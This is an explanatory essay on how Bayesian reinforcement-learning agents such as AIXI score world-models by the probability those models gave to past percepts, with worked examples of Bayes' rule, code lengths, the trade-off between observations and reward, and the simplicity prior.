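# How a Bayesian agent predicts reward: scoring world-models by the probability they gave to the past

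## Agents, percepts and world-models

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs that learn to act by trial and error. Such a program, called an agent, receives numerical rewards that indicate how well it is doing, and its task is to maximise their total. A Bayesian agent holds many candidate models of its world at once, with a degree of credence in each. It raises its credence in the models that predicted its experience well and lowers its credence in the others. It then picks the actions that should bring the most reward according to the models it still finds credible. The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an idealised design from 2000. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but its definition is short and precise, and much of the theory about such agents starts from it.

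### The loop

An agent and its environment take turns. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations are the readings of its cameras and other sensors. Its reward might come from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a goal.

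The history is the full list of actions and percepts so far. If $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $e_t$ is the percept that follows it, the history after three steps is $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 a_3 e_3$. Everything the agent has learned about its world comes from this list. A policy is a rule that maps each possible history to either a single action or a probability for each action.

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a "Two Coins Game". In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the number of heads is the observation, and the percept is the observation together with the reward. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess 1 until two heads have come up five rounds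 in a row, and guess 2 from then on".

The loop makes one large simplification by placing the agent outside its environment, so that the two interact only through actions and percepts. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the agent and environment as two computing machines joined by two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot read. Leike points out that this separation is accurate for a program that plays chess or Go but often false elsewhere, since a real agent is part of its environment and runs on hardware inside it. Most of the theory keeps the simplification because nobody has an equally well-developed account of decisions without it.

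### World-models

A world-model is a hypothesis about how the environment responds. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that designs a reward-seeking agent meant to have no use for power over the outside world, define it as a function. The inputs are the whole history and the next action, and the output is a probability for every possible percept. In symbols, a world-model $\nu$ supplies

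$$\nu(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}\, a_t).$$

The vertical bar means "given", and the expression is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing if another is true. For example, the probability that two fair coins both land heads is 1/4, but given that the first has landed heads, it rises to 1/2.

Here is the world-model of the Two Coins Game in which the coins are fair and the payout follows the stated rule. Each row corresponds to one action.

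| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4, reward 1 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 0 |
| 1 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 1 | 1/4, reward 0 |
| 2 | 1/4, reward 0 | 1/2, reward 0 | 1/4, reward 1 |

Every other percept, such as a correct guess with no payout, has probability zero. (Legg and Hutter's formula combines the two losing outcomes of a guess of 0 or 2 into a single probability of 3/4.) The probabilities add up to one within each row but not across the whole table, because the table doesn't assign probabilities to the guesses.

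By design, a world-model takes actions as given and predicts only the percepts that follow them. As Leike puts it, an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. The agent will choose the action, so it needs a prediction for each option, such as what percept would follow a guess of 0 and what would follow a guess of 2. A percept may depend on the current action and any earlier ones, and the only restriction is that it may not depend on later ones.

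The probability of a complete history is the product of two factors for each step, one from the policy and one from the world-model. Suppose a policy picks guess 1 or guess 2 with equal probability, and the world-model gives probability 1/2 to one head and a dollar after a guess of 1. The probability that the first round consists of a guess of 1, one head and a dollar is then 1/2 times 1/2, or 1/4.

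World-models in this theory may also depend on the entire past, which most of reinforcement learning does not allow. The usual assumption is that the environment is a Markov decision process, meaning that the next percept depends only on the latest observation and the current action. Many video games nearly satisfy this assumption if the last few frames count as one observation. Ordinary life does not. Leike gives the example of a supermarket shopper, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it. Another example comes from Legg and Hutter, who use it for a different purpose. A questioner lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks of each in turn, "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no, but does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth round. To predict this correctly, a model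 has to depend on the number of rounds played, because the notes look the same.

This generality rules out standard algorithms for Markov decision processes, which learn by visiting the same states repeatedly and averaging what happens there. If the state is the whole history, no state recurs, because the history is one step longer each time. The agent instead needs hypotheses, its world-models, that carry over from the histories it has seen to those it has not.

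Hutter allows two readings of the probabilities. The environment may really behave at random, or it may be fully determined while the agent has only partial information about it. A probability of 1/2 for one head could describe physical chance in the toss or ignorance of how the coins left the hand, and the calculations are the same either way.

### Reward is part of the prediction

The table's entries cover rewards as well as coins. A world-model has to assign probabilities to whole percepts, so it includes some account, right or wrong, of when reward arrives.

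The agent compares actions by their expected value, which is the average of the possible amounts, each weighted by its probability. A bet that pays a dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 50 cents. In the table above, a guess of 1 also has an expected value of 50 cents, and a guess of 0 or 2 has an expected value of 25 cents.

In one rival world-model, each coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and the payout rule is the stated one. Two heads then come up with probability 0.64 and one head with probability 0.32, so the best guess is 2. In a second rival, the coins are fair but the game pays for wrong guesses. A guess of 1 is still worth 50 cents under that model, while 0 and 2 are worth 75 cents each. The second rival gives the same probabilities for the coin tosses as the original table and differs only in the payouts. An agent could therefore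 predict the observations as well as anyone can and still be wrong about what earns reward. In this game the error would not last, because each round shows the guess, the coins and the payout together, but in richer worlds it can persist.

Legg and Hutter consider two alternatives to having the agent find out what is rewarded. Building in a goal limits the agent to that goal. Explaining a goal in language requires an agent that already understands language well, which is too much to assume at the start. A reward signal avoids both problems. The agent always aims to maximise reward, and whoever controls the signal can attach it to winning a game or solving a puzzle. Hutter also argues that reward should come from the environment because people will eventually be the environment, and they want to dictate to the agent what counts as good rather than have the agent dictate it to them.

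That flexible definition leaves the source of reward open. Legg and Hutter write that "we have not said anything about what causes different levels of reward to occur," and nothing in the loop shows the agent the cause. The agent therefore has to predict reward without a reward function, which is a rule that returns the reward for any situation. A chess program has something similar. Its programmers wrote in the rule for checkmate, so it can apply that rule to any position it can construct, including positions no game has ever reached. The Bayesian agent has no such rule, so it relies on the rewards it has received so far and a set of world-models that predict further ones. When it evaluates a plan that leads somewhere new, every reward figure in the calculation comes from those models.

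Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, includes the same restriction in his definition of the agents he discusses. They cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical situations and can learn about it only by observing it operate. He gives the example of someone who expects not to enjoy a film a second time and then enjoys it more than the first. Unlike AIXI, Byrnes's agents store their reward predictions separately from their model of the world, whereas a world-model in the sense used here predicts observation and reward together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with an informal overview of AIXI, similarly describes an agent that knows neither the true dynamics of its environment nor the true reward function and treats every computable version of both as a hypothesis.

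If all the models with significant weight are wrong about the reward in a situation the agent has never met, no part of the agent can correct them until it reaches that situation, which it may never do.

### Where the scheme comes from

The prediction half is the older one. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) treated induction as extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols, and claimed that almost every induction problem can be put in this form. One of his four models was Bayesian. It gave each sequence a prior probability based on the computer programs that produce it, with shorter programs counting for more. Solomonoff said the paper contained few rigorous results. His theory covered how to predict what comes next in a sequence, but not how to choose actions.

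The planning half of AIXI comes from sequential decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern wrote classic works on it in the 1940s, as did Richard Bellman in the 1950s. The theory gives the best course of action in an uncertain world if the true probabilities are known. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) describes sequential decision theory and Solomonoff's theory of induction as otherwise unconnected, and says that Solomonoff's theory stagnated for more than twenty years before work on AIXI began.

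The decision-theoretic formula for the best action uses the true probabilities, which an agent in an unknown world does not have. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter replaced them with Solomonoff's universal distribution. Solomonoff's original distribution did not include actions, so Hutter first extended it to take actions as conditions. He named the model AIξ, after the Greek letter for the distribution, and called reward "credit". A second report by Hutter, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (December 2000), still used AIξ, but the spelling AIXI was in use by January 2003.

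Hutter presented AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Leike, who wrote his thesis under Hutter's supervision, disputes that. He argues that AIXI's performance depends heavily on its prior, and that we should read AIXI as a description of an ideal learner that leaves out implementation details, not as a blueprint. That reading seems right, and the theory is still useful under it, because faster hardware will not remove a difficulty that persists with unlimited computing power.

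Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns directly how much reward each action tends to bring in the long run, without modelling what the world will do in between. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) extends this approach to the general setting with an agent called AIQI, which makes Bayesian predictions of its own future returns without simulating the environment or planning.

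In Cohen and colleagues' formulation, an agent that uses world-models repeats three operations. It scores each model by the probability the model gave to the percepts that occurred, given the actions taken. It then weights each model by using Bayes' rule to combine that score with its initial credence in the model. Finally, it plans by choosing the policy with the highest expected reward according to the model or models with the highest weights.

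## Scoring a world-model by the probability it gave to the past

In statistics, the probability that a model gave to the data is called the model's likelihood. A world-model gives probabilities one step at a time, so the agent has to build the likelihood for a whole history from the probabilities of single steps.

### Multiplying the steps together

The probability of rain today and tomorrow is the probability of rain today times the probability of rain tomorrow given rain today. The same rule applies to percepts. For two steps,

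$$\nu(e_1 e_2 \mid a_1 a_2) = \nu(e_1 \mid a_1)\;\nu(e_2 \mid a_1 e_1 a_2).$$

The factor for $e_1$ can leave out $a_2$ because percepts do not depend on later actions. Applying the rule again at each further step gives the likelihood of a history of any length $n$:

$$\nu(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \nu(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}\, a_t).$$

The symbol $\prod$ means "multiply together". Each factor is conditional on everything before it, so the formula does not assume that the steps are independent. The agent keeps a running product for each model and multiplies it by the probability the model gave to the latest percept, so it doesn't have to go back over old data.

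Suppose an agent can press three buttons, A, B and C. Each press gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent observes nothing else. It considers three world-models.

| | A pays | B pays | C pays | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The agent presses A twice and gets paid both times. It presses B and gets nothing. It presses A again and gets paid, then presses A once more and gets nothing. The likelihood of this history under Model 1 is

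$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.0717.$$

The 0.7 is the probability that B does not pay. Model 2 gave probability 0.5 to every outcome, so its likelihood is $0.5^5$, or 0.03125. Model 3 gave probability 1 to each of the first four outcomes and 0 to the fifth, so its likelihood is 0.

A model's likelihood means little except relative to another model's. Every new factor is at most 1, so even an excellent model's likelihood shrinks as the history grows, unless the model gave probability 1 to everything that happened.

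### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior weight $w(\nu)$, the agent's credence in the model before any percept arrived. The posterior weight is

$$w(\nu \mid \text{history}) = \frac{w(\nu)\;\nu(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)}{\sum_{\nu'} w(\nu')\;\nu'(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the models in the class. Dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. This sum is also the probability that the mixture gave to the history.

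After four steps, the likelihoods of Models 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3584, 0.0625 and 1. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.0896, 0.0156 and 0.5, which sum to 0.6052. Dividing each product by that sum gives posterior weights of 0.148, 0.026 and 0.826. The table shows how the weights change at each step.

| Latest event | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
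| A pays | 0.242 | 0.152 | 0.606 |
| A pays | 0.221 | 0.087 | 0.692 |
| B does not pay | 0.174 | 0.049 | 0.777 |
| A pays | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.826 |
| A does not pay | 0.696 | 0.304 | 0 |

Just before the fifth step, the mixture assigned a probability of about 96 percent to A giving a reward again. A then gave no reward. Model 3, which held most of the weight, had assigned this outcome probability zero, so its weight fell to zero. No later success can raise it, because zero times anything is zero.

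Model 2's weight fell from 0.25 to 0.026 by the fourth step because it had given each event less probability than its rivals did, although it had given none of them a probability of zero. Model 1 also lost weight over those four steps, even though each outcome was the one to which it had given the higher probability. Posterior weight is relative, and Model 3 had given the sequence of outcomes a higher probability still. Model 1's weight then rose to 0.696 after an event to which it had given a probability of only 0.2.

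A model therefore risks losing all its posterior weight when it gives an outcome a probability of exactly zero. If Model 3 had given each of its predictions a probability of 0.99 instead of 1, perhaps to allow for a faulty payout sensor, its likelihood would have been only about 4% lower after four steps. After the fifth step, its likelihood would have been about 0.0096, and it would have kept a posterior weight of about 0.157.

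*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies browser demonstrations of AIXI and its relatives, gives a more visual example. An agent walks around a small maze in which one tile hides a reward dispenser, and each of its world-models puts the dispenser on a different tile. As the agent explores, posterior weight moves from the tiles it has visited to those it hasn't. In the standard maze, the dispenser gives a reward only 75 percent of the time, so each unrewarded visit to a tile multiplies the likelihood of the model that puts the dispenser there by 0.25 but never brings it to zero.

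Aslanides also tested an agent that plans with the simplest model that has not yet been ruled out. In a maze where the dispenser always gives reward, this agent checks the tiles in order, since each visit without reward rules out one model. It fails in the maze with the unreliable dispenser, probably because a visit without reward never rules out the simplest model there, so the agent never moves on to another.

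### Why the agent's own choices drop out

The likelihood leaves out the probability that the agent would choose the actions it chose. One might expect those probabilities to matter, since the actions are part of the history. To see why they don't, put them in. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the probability of the complete history under a model $\nu$ is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}) \;\times\; \prod_{t=1}^{n} \nu(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}\, a_t).$$

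The product of policy terms does not contain $\nu$, so it is the same for every world-model. It multiplies the numerator of Bayes' rule and every term of the denominator, so it cancels. If the agent in the example picks each button with probability 1/3, its five choices have a probability of 1/243, and dividing all three likelihoods by 243 does not change the posterior weights. Cohen and colleagues include the policy in their version of Bayes' rule and then remark that the result does not depend on it. They require only that the history has a probability above zero under the mixture, since otherwise the rule would divide by zero.

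The policy term cancels only when it is the same in every hypothesis. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give an example where it differs. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one, and a program learns a probability model from records of the expert at work. In those records, opening box 1 is perfect evidence that the prize is in box 1.

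Now the program has to choose a box itself, without being told where the prize is. The model gives each box a probability of 1/2, so the program picks one at random. If it then treats its choice as one more line in the expert's records, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked. The correct probability is still 1/2, because a random pick carries no information about the prize.

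Ortega and colleagues put the two calculations side by side. With $\theta$ for the location of the prize, $a$ for the choice and $o$ for what is in the opened box, the mistaken posterior is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\;P(a \mid \theta)\;P(o \mid \theta, a),$$

and the correct one is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\;P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

The extra term, $P(a \mid \theta)$, describes how an informed expert chooses. It differs from one location to the other, so it does not cancel. A world-model has no such term, because it predicts only percepts. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and control theory avoid the delusion for this reason. They treat an action as selecting the distribution of percepts, not as a random event to be explained.

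Someone else's actions can be evidence. In the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed, a human mentor sometimes selects the actions. The agent keeps a separate set of hypotheses about the mentor's policy and scores them by the probability they gave to the mentor's choices. It multiplies the weight of a mentor hypothesis by the weight of a world-model to get the weight of the pair. The mentor's choices therefore change what the agent expects of the mentor, but not the weights of the world-models. This is simple, but it discards information whenever the mentor, like the expert with the boxes, knows something about the world that the agent does not.

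The agent's choices determine which predictions are tested. In the button example, the agent never pressed C, so the history contains no evidence about whether C gives reward 95 percent of the time or never.

### The score in bits

Products of thousands of small probabilities are awkward to handle, so people commonly take logarithms, which turn the products into sums. A model's score in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of its likelihood, so lower scores are better. Each event adds 0 bits to the score if the model gave it probability 1, 1 bit if it gave it 1/2, 2 bits if it gave it 1/4, and infinitely many if it gave it 0.

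In the example, Model 1 adds 0.32 bits to its total each time A gives a reward, 0.51 bits when B gives none, and 2.32 bits when A gives none, for a total of 3.80 bits. Model 2 adds 1 bit per step, for a total of 5 bits. Model 1's total is 1.2 bits lower, and since the two models began with equal weights, its posterior weight is $2^{1.2}$, or about 2.3, times as large. The prior can be included in the same total. A prior weight of 0.5 adds 1 bit, and a prior weight of 0.25 adds 2 bits. A model whose combined total is 10 bits lower than another's has a posterior weight about a thousand times larger.

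The score also corresponds to a code length. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* (Hutter, 2009) uses the standard result that if a model gives a sequence probability $P$, a code can record the sequence in about $-\log_2 P$ bits. A world-model that scores well therefore compresses the agent's percepts well, given the actions.

### Why hindsight earns nothing

Retrodiction means assigning a probability to each percept that has already occurred, using only the history before it. When the agent scores a model on the third percept, for example, the model gets only the first two percepts and the first three actions as input. The score is the same whether the agent calculates it when the percept occurs or years later.

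This rules out scoring a model with a rate taken from the outcomes it is supposed to predict. The four presses of A paid, paid, paid and did not pay. A rate of 3/4, calculated afterwards, gives that sequence a probability of $0.75^3 \times 0.25$, or 0.105, which is 3.25 bits. A model that learns the rate as it goes might start with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and use the running proportion. Its probabilities for the four outcomes are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 1/5, and their product is 0.05, or 4.32 bits, so hindsight appeared to save about 1.1 bits.

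That saving disappears once we count the bits needed to record the fitted rate, which has to be recorded along with the outcomes. Hutter calculates that this takes about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for $n$ outcomes of this kind, or 1 bit for four outcomes. He compares several ways of coding such a sequence, including the fitted rate and the running proportion, and finds that they all give essentially the same length.

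A more extreme form of hindsight is a model that lists what happened. "The five presses will give pay, pay, nothing, pay, nothing" has a likelihood of 1, better than any of the three models. But if the class contains that list, it should also contain the other 31 possible lists of five outcomes. If the agent divides some prior weight equally among all 32, then after five steps 31 of them have dropped to zero, and the remaining list has 1/32 of the group's original weight. Model 2, which treated every press so far as a fair coin, also has a likelihood of 1/32, so the lists as a group have done exactly as well as random guessing.

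The penalty on the surviving list comes entirely from the prior, not the likelihood, because the prior had to spread its weight over the alternatives before the agent pressed anything. If someone could add a model to the class after seeing the data and give it a large prior weight, nothing in the scheme would penalise that model.

### When observations outweigh reward

In the button example the reward is all there is to predict. In most settings it is a tiny part of the percept. The cost of a percept with observation $o_t$ and reward $r_t$ splits into two parts,

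$$-\log_2 \nu(o_t r_t \mid \cdot) = -\log_2 \nu(o_t \mid \cdot) \;-\; \log_2 \nu(r_t \mid \cdot, o_t),$$

where the dot stands for the earlier history and the current action. Bayes' rule adds the two parts together and treats a bit saved on one as equal to a bit saved on the other, although the agent's aim is to maximise reward.

Suppose each observation consists of 1,000 bits and the reward is 0 or 1 equally often. A model that can't predict the reward at all gives it a probability of 1/2 and loses 1 bit per step, while a model that predicts it perfectly loses nothing. Losing 0.001 bit less on each of the 1,000 observation bits improves a model's score by the same 1 bit per step. If each observation bit is 1 about 51.9 percent of the time, a model can do this by learning only that slight bias.

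Model R predicts reward perfectly and treats every observation bit as a fair coin. Model O captures the bias in the observation bits and treats the reward as a fair coin. The two models tie in the probability they gave to the past. If the bias is slightly stronger, so that Model O saves 0.002 bit on each observation bit, Model O gains 1 bit on Model R at every step. After 20 steps, its weight relative to Model R has grown a millionfold. If these are the only two models in the class, the agent by then predicts reward no better than chance, even though it started with a model that predicts reward perfectly.

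But a rich class would also contain a model that predicts both observations and reward well. Such a model matches Model O on the observations and saves one more bit per step on the reward. If it is more complicated and starts 50 bits behind Model O in the prior, it catches up after 50 steps and then pulls ahead. Bayes' rule trades observations against reward only when every available model is deficient in one or the other.

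*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), which describes a working program modelled on AIXI, supports this reply with a theorem whose proof is adapted from Hutter. If the class contains the true environment with prior weight $w$, the sum of the mixture's expected squared prediction errors over the whole history is at most $-\ln w$. The theorem covers whole percepts, but its proof bounds relative entropy, a stronger measure of error that cannot increase when only part of a percept is considered. The same limit therefore applies to the reward predictions alone, however large the observations are.

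The limit on total squared error depends on the true environment's prior weight. If that weight is 2^-1,000,000, or a million bits, because the environment includes everything needed to generate a camera image, the limit is about 693,000. An agent could predict reward badly for a very long time without exceeding it. Rare rewards slow learning further. If a reward arrives in one step out of a thousand on average, a model that predicts exactly when it arrives gains only about 0.011 bit per step over a model that captures only the frequency. If the better model starts 50 bits behind, it would need about 4,400 steps to catch up, compared with 50 in the coin-flip case.

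### Evidence from learned world-models

The reply also assumes that the class is rich. Practical programs usually train a single neural network of limited size, and a network that uses its capacity on scenery has less left for anything else. The best-studied example is Dreamer, a series of programs that learn a world-model from images and then train a policy on that model's predictions. Such programs try to maximise the logarithm of the probability of all observations and rewards, given the actions (Li, 2026, *Contrastive World Models*). This is the likelihood score with its sign reversed, and it contains one term for observations and another for reward. Computing it exactly is intractable, so the programs maximise a lower bound.

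The two terms differ greatly in size. *HarmonyDream* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured them in DreamerV2 on simulated robot tasks such as pulling a lever. The reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss, which adds up the errors over every pixel and colour channel. In one recorded attempt, the robot failed to lift the lever. The standard model had learned a false correlation between the movements of the arm and those of the lever, so its reward predictions were wrong. A model trained with 100 times the weight on reward did not make this mistake. Agents also learned considerably faster with a higher reward weight.

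This is good evidence for the imbalance, though the remedy departs from Bayes' rule. Multiplying the reward loss by 100 is like counting every reward 100 times. Doing so may produce a more useful model, but the resulting weights are no longer credences justified by the data.

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, built a test with a background that is intricate and completely predictable but useless. A simulated cheetah runs in front of one of 2,500 grids of coloured squares, chosen by the elapsed time and the agent's previous action. DreamerV3 learned to reproduce the background accurately, but the cheetah blurred or vanished into the squares. Backgrounds that the model could not learn did less harm, as one would expect from the log score. Noise that no model can predict lowers every model's score equally and leaves their ranking unchanged, but a model can raise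 its score by predicting useless detail.

Li found that Dreamer can fail when the scenery is less orderly. Li's alternative trains the model to pick out the correct future image from a set of others and never reconstructs pixels. Dreamer did about as well as this alternative with ordinary backgrounds. When natural video played behind the simulated body, Dreamer made little progress on any of three tasks and the alternative did much better. Li attributes this to the video dominating the loss. As Li acknowledges, the experiments were small, with three runs per condition, and used an older architecture. They are also better evidence about training than about Bayesian scoring, because the part of a video that no model can predict would not affect a comparison between fixed models but can still swamp the signal that adjusts a network's parameters.

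*Segment to Focus* (2026) provides further evidence by changing what the score covers. A model scored on the full image reproduced a distracting video and even the shaking of the camera in fine detail. When the score covered only the pixels of the agent's body, the model rendered the body sharply and everything else as a vague texture.

*DreamSmooth* (2023) found that, in tasks where rewards are rare, enlarging the part of the network that predicts reward made almost no difference, but smoothing the rewards over time helped. The scarcity of examples explained some, but not all, of the difficulty.

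### Scoring on reward alone

Leaving observations out of the score would stop them from crowding out reward, but when Ma and colleagues removed the observation loss from DreamerV2 altogether, it learned worse and less reliably. *TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) describes reward as a much weaker training signal, one that often fails to produce adequate representations of what the camera sees. Its program keeps the image loss but applies it only to the regions that a learned filter lets through. Reward alone gives an agent few bits to learn from when an informative reward arrives only once every thousand steps. The agent's camera supplies thousands of numbers at every step, and some of them show how the world works.

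Scoring a model by its predicted rewards also has a theoretical drawback. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares this score with one based on the likelihood of what the agent observes. To guarantee a good model, the likelihood score needs data that cover the relevant situations and actions, while the reward score needs data that cover whole sequences of them, which is a much stricter requirement.

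Hutter proposed a compromise in which a rule condenses the history into a summary, called a state. The score counts the bits needed to record the states, and then the rewards given those states, but not the raw observations. In his example, each observation is a fair coin flip, coded as 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous flip plus the current one. If the state contains nothing, each reward takes 2 bits. If it contains the current flip, the state and the reward each take 1 bit per step, for the same total. If it contains the last two flips, the state still takes only 1 bit per step, because one of the flips is already known from the previous state, and the reward takes none. The score therefore selects the two-flip summary, which is the right one. A summary that kept the whole history would predict reward equally well, but no state would ever repeat, so the agent could learn nothing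 from it.

This focuses the score on reward while keeping the structure that reward depends on. But as Hutter acknowledges, the score can no longer be read straightforwardly as the probability of everything the agent has received. Someone also still has to find the right summary, which is hard to do in advance. Hutter points out that small details of an image are irrelevant to driving a car, but a buyer can use them to tell whether a painting is an original or a copy.

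## Where the hypotheses and their prior weights come from

Bayes' rule takes the model class and the prior weights as given, so the designer has to supply both. Some mistakes in them will remain no matter how much experience the agent gets.

In the earlier example with three buttons, Model 3 could not recover once its weight had fallen to zero. A model that starts with a prior weight of zero can never gain any. Leike describes such a hypothesis as refuted from the beginning. Leaving a model out of the class has the same effect. Suppose that button A gives a reward on every third press, but the agent's three models each give A a fixed chance of reward: 0.8, 0.5 or 1. After a million presses of A, nearly all the weight is on Model 2, and the agent still gives every press an even chance of reward, because no model in the class can represent the pattern that is plain in the history.

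An agent that might meet almost anything therefore needs a very large class. AIXI's class contains every world-model that a computer could run.

### How a machine defines a world-model

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. It can carry out any calculation that an ordinary programming language can express. To serve as a world-model, the machine needs two inputs: the agent's actions and a supply of random bits, which are like fair coin flips. At each step it reads the latest action and as many random bits as it needs, then writes a percept before it receives the next action. The probability that the model gives to a sequence of percepts is the chance that the machine writes that sequence when it receives the given actions and random bits.

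For example, a machine could respond to button A by reading two random bits and paying unless both are 0, which gives a payout probability of 3/4. To get a probability of 0.8, it can treat the random bits as the binary digits of a fraction between 0 and 1, read until it is clear whether the fraction is below 0.8, and pay if it is. A machine for a fully determined world never reads the random bits. Since a machine can store anything on its work tape, its next percept can depend on the whole history, and it can easily count presses in threes.

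Each machine has a finite table of rules, so we can list them all in order. A universal machine can imitate any machine on the list if it first reads a description of that machine, much as one computer can run many programs.

Some machines on the list calculate forever without writing the next percept. No general procedure can tell which machines will do this, so nobody can remove them in advance. Their probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. Some researchers interpret the missing probability as the chance that the world ends. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026), a critical chapter by a philosopher of science, treats it mainly as a formal device. The reason for including it concerns computability, discussed below.

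Using this class means assuming that the world is computable. Leike argues that this assumption is weak, because current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Sterkenburg replies that it is still an assumption about nature, and one that is hard to evaluate. Both points seem right. The class covers far more than any practical program does, but an agent that uses it rules out some logically possible worlds before its first percept.

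### Weighting models by the length of their descriptions

An infinite class cannot have equal weights, because the weights have to add up to at most one. AIXI's prior gives a model less weight the longer its description is:

$$w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$, the model's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on a fixed universal machine, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight. The weights sum to at most one provided that no complete program is the beginning of another. If someone wrote a program by flipping a coin for each bit, a particular 10-bit program would come up with probability $2^{-10}$, and under this condition no sequence of flips could produce two different programs, so the probabilities of all programs could not add up to more than one.

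The prior is a mathematical version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. It also keeps every explanation that the percepts have not ruled out, so a complicated model can end up with the most weight if it predicts well enough.

Suppose again that button A pays on every third press, and that the agent presses nothing else. A simple model with a 10-bit description gives each press a 1/3 chance of paying. It loses 0.58 bits on each press that does not pay and 1.58 bits on each press that does, or about 2.75 bits every three presses. A longer model with a 30-bit description counts the presses and predicts every outcome with probability 1, so it loses nothing. The table shows the sum of each model's loss and the length of its description.

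| Presses of A | Simple model | Longer model | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 bits | 30 bits | 1,048,576 to 1 for the simple model |
| 12 | 21.0 bits | 30 bits | 505 to 1 for the simple model |
| 21 | 29.3 bits | 30 bits | 1.6 to 1 for the simple model |
| 24 | 32.0 bits | 30 bits | 4.1 to 1 for the longer model |
| 30 | 37.5 bits | 30 bits | 187 to 1 for the longer model |

Realistic descriptions are much longer than these, but only the difference in length affects the odds. After 23 presses, the longer model's better predictions outweigh its 20 extra bits. If A had given reward at random a third of the time, a wrong prediction would have ruled out the longer model almost at once.

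The same mixture has another definition, which Leike gives for AIXI. Feed the universal machine the agent's actions and a tape of coin flips. The mixture's probability for the percepts so far is the chance that the machine writes them:

$$\xi(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum runs over the programs $p$ that write those percepts when they receive those actions, and $|p|$ is the length of the program. The two definitions agree because the coin flips do two jobs. The first flips may happen to spell out the description of a model, and the later ones then serve as that model's random bits.

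### The total cost of not knowing the world

Suppose the true world, $\mu$, is in the class with prior weight $w$. An agent that knew $\mu$ would predict with it from the start. The Bayesian agent predicts with the mixture, $\xi$, so it usually loses more bits. The following argument puts an upper bound on the extra loss.

1. The mixture's probability for a history is the sum of every model's prior weight times its likelihood. One term in that sum is $w$ times the likelihood of $\mu$.
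2. None of the other terms is negative, so the whole sum is at least as large as that one term: $\xi(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) \ge w\,\mu(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n)$.
3. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality and turns the product into a sum:

$$-\log_2 \xi(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

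The left side is the mixture's total loss over the history, and the first term on the right is the true model's total loss. The mixture therefore loses at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than the true model. If $w$ is $2^{-100}$, the bound is 100 bits, however long the history is. With the simplicity prior, the bound is $K(\mu)$, the length of the shortest description of the true world.

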